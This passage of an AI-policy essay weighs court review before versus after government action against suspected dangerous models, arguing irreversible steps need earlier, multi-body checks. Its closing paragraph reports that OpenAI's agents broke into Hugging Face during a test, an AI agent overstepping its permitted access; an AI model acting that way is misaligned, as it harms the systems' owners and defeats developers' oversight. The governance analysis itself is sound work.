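Suppose officials suspect that a model is dangerous, and a court needs 30 days to examine the evidence. Requiring the court's approval before the government acts would leave a dangerous model available for those 30 days, while letting the government act first could make a safe model unavailable for as long. If officials' suspicions are right one time in five, acting first is better when a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm per day as the loss of a safe one. A faster court would reduce the harm under both arrangements, so giving judges technical staff would help whichever one a country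 chose.

Later review has to constrain officials in practice, though. Judges may defer to them on national security, and companies that depend on government contracts may prefer not to sue.

Checks after the fact are no use against harm that is immediate and irreversible, such as deaths in an attack that a model made possible. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue more broadly that rules for AI often arrive after a system's design has had widespread effects that the law can't easily undo. If releasing a model's weights could lead to mass deaths, someone has to check the model first, even though such checks will delay some safe models too.

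The same reasoning applies to the government's own actions. One official could order a temporary stop to a model and answer to a court later, because the order is mostly reversible. Several independent bodies should have to agree before the government takes over a developer or gives an AI system military command, because a court might no longer be able to stop the government afterward.

Deciding which steps are irreversible would still take good judgment, and the check has to come early enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review just before release would have come too late.
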